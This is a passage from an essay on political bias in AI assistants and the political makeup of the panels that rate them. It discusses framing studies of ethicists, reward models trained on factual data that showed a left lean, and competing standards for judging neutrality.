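A later study by Horvath and Wiegmann, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, had slightly more favorable results for ethicists. It tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five biases. Among the philosophers, only the effect of "saved" and "die" wording was clearly significant. Laypeople were also influenced by whether a question about diverting a shark mentioned the five swimmers this would save or the fisherman it would kill. But the groups didn't differ significantly overall, and the shark result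 wouldn't be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

None of these biases favours a political party, so they can't explain why ethicists lean left. But they weaken the claim that ethicists' training makes their judgments about cases especially stable. Laypeople were at least as easy to influence, so this isn't a reason to replace ethicists with ordinary raters. A company could reduce the problem by showing cases to different advisers in different orders.

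*Bioethicists Today* reports that bioethicists' moral theories predict their views on particular issues. This may be another sign of careful reasoning, since we would expect it if they worked out their verdicts from principles, but people can also choose principles to fit verdicts they already hold. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found some evidence of this in their 2012 study. Either 46% or 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, depending on the order of the cases. The doctrine says it is worse to use a person's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. The later study didn't reproduce that result, although the choice of cases did affect philosophers' support for another principle.

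Shared politics may also help explain why philosophers with rival theories mostly agree about capital punishment. Or their theories may support the same conclusion, which would be some reason to accept that conclusion.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether a waiting period for gun purchases reduces deaths is a factual question, so researchers can check whether a left-leaning panel's answer is right by comparing places with and without the rule. But they cannot determine from death rates whether a given reduction in deaths justifies making law-abiding people wait, because that is a question of value.

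Political diversity can help a panel with both factual questions and questions of value. On a factual question, a conservative might notice a flaw in a study that liberals had accepted too easily, much as politically mixed teams seemed to make better moderation decisions. But once the evidence is strong, adding people who reject it won't make the panel more accurate. On a question of value, a more diverse panel can hear more of the relevant considerations, even if nobody can prove who is right.

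Real answers often mix the two. "Gun control works" sounds factual, but whether it is true depends on which laws and outcomes the speaker means. An answer can also lean politically while containing only true statements, for example by giving the number of gun deaths but leaving out how many times people used guns in self-defence.

### A left lean from true-or-false training

If a lean could come from learning facts alone, the panel's politics might have little to do with it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this by training reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They started with three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models, and used four sets of data:

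- TruthfulQA, which contains questions designed to draw false answers from language models
- FEVER, which contains claims based on Wikipedia
- SciQ, which contains science questions
- a set of obvious truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini

The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements that GPT-3.5 had written. One pair matched a left-leaning claim that investing in clean energy would create jobs with a right-leaning claim that subsidies for it distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. The left-leaning statements got higher scores on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. Larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary preference data also favoured the left-leaning statements.

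Fulay and colleagues first checked the factual datasets for political content by searching for political keywords and reading the matches. They found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. For example, the correct answer to one science question was that human actions are the main cause of recent global warming. They removed this material before the training that produced the results above.

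They also checked whether writing style could explain the lean. If false statements and conservative ones both used the word "not" more often, for example, a reward model might penalise conservative statements for their wording. A simple model based only on sequences of up to three words showed a similar lean when trained on the AI-written facts, so style may explain the result for that dataset. The simple model didn't show a matching pattern on the other three datasets.

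The next table gives the reward for right-leaning statements minus the reward for left-leaning ones, calculated by adding each topic's effect to the overall effect in the paper's statistical model. Negative numbers mean a left lean. The columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Topic | Trained on facts | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
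| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Healthcare | +0.02 | −0.54 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

These results make it harder to blame a panel for a model's lean. Even if a survey found that the people who compiled the facts were mostly Democrats, that would be weak evidence that their politics had shaped the reward models, because almost none of the facts were political. A conservative panel that rewarded accuracy and ignored politics might also produce a left-leaning model.

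But the results don't show that left-wing positions are true. If they did, truth would favour the left on unions and the right on the death penalty, and both are largely questions of value. The lean may have come from the base models, since other reward models have inherited values from theirs, or from the way GPT-3.5 wrote the two sides' statements. One check would be to swap the labels and train the same models to prefer falsehoods. If they still leaned left, learning the truth couldn't be the cause. Fulay and colleagues say the source of the lean needs more research, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

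Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, goes much further and argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Hagendorff also argues that researchers who treat the lean as a problem are in effect arguing against making models safe. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues and suggests that truthful models lean left because they accept the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change. The table fits that explanation poorly, because the models trained on facts had a weaker left lean on climate change than on unions, immigration or LGBTQ+ rights.

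The argument about harm has a different weakness, which is that an instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle what counts as harmful. Opponents of abortion believe it harms a child, and many gun owners believe strict gun laws leave people unable to defend themselves. Hagendorff also observes that companies' rules leave out values that conservatives tend to emphasise, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. If so, the lean comes partly from which values the rule-writers chose to include, and other people could have made a different choice.

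### Biased compared with what?

A claim of bias needs a standard of comparison, and the same answers can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, Aldahoul and colleagues scored views on gun control on a scale where the average strong Democrat is 0 and the average strong Republican is 1. GPT 5.4 and the median voter both scored 0.33, so the model matched the median voter but was closer to the average strong Democrat than to the average strong Republican.

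| Standard | An unbiased model would | Verdict on GPT 5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizen | Score 0.33, like the median voter | No lean |
| Midpoint between the parties | Score 0.5 | Leans left |
| Expert consensus | Agree with specialists | Depends on the specialists and the question |
| Declining to take sides | Give no position | Biased, whatever its score |

Each standard has problems. The average citizen's views differ between Texas and Germany, and may be factually wrong. The midpoint moves whenever a party moves, so a model could become "biased" without changing any of its answers. If one party adopts a false belief, the midpoint also moves toward that belief.

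Expert consensus is the best standard for well-studied facts, but on questions of value it also reflects the experts' politics. It depends, too, on which experts are chosen. Public health researchers and constitutional lawyers, for example, may see gun laws very differently. A model can avoid these problems on questions of value by not taking sides, but somebody still has to decide which questions are contested. A model that gave no answer on whether humans are warming the planet would favor one side by presenting the question as open.

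A position paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), argues that complete neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable, but that developers can approximate it. They can aim for balance in a single response, across all of one system's responses, or across all the AI models that people use. The last option would let individual models lean as long as others leaned the other way, but it wouldn't help people who use only one assistant.

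A developer can use different standards for different questions. It could follow the evidence on whether waiting periods reduce deaths and present both sides on whether the reduction is worth the restriction. The political makeup of the panel would then matter most for the second question.

### Public prejudice and public acceptance

Matching the public would also mean copying its prejudices. A model matched to American opinion in 1960 would have disapproved of marriage between Black and White people. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* argues more generally that the most popular conclusion isn't always the most justified. But it warns that automatically deferring to a small group of experts can also enshrine prejudices.

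Supporters of a more representative panel can reply that a system used by everyone needs acceptance from all sides. If conservatives see an assistant as a liberal product, they may distrust it even when it gives them accurate medical advice. Gregg, who opposes copying public opinion, accepts that public rules are legitimate only if everyone affected could in principle rationally agree to them, and that lasting policies need public support. Gregg thinks people can trust experts they disagree with, partly because policy changes tend to be gradual and open to debate. This reason applies less well to an assistant, which can change overnight and answers each user in private.

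People can accept a model that disagrees with them, though. A gun owner might accept an assistant that cites evidence for waiting periods, provided it also describes the case for gun rights in terms gun owners recognise as their own. A panel with no gun owners would struggle to judge whether the assistant had done that.
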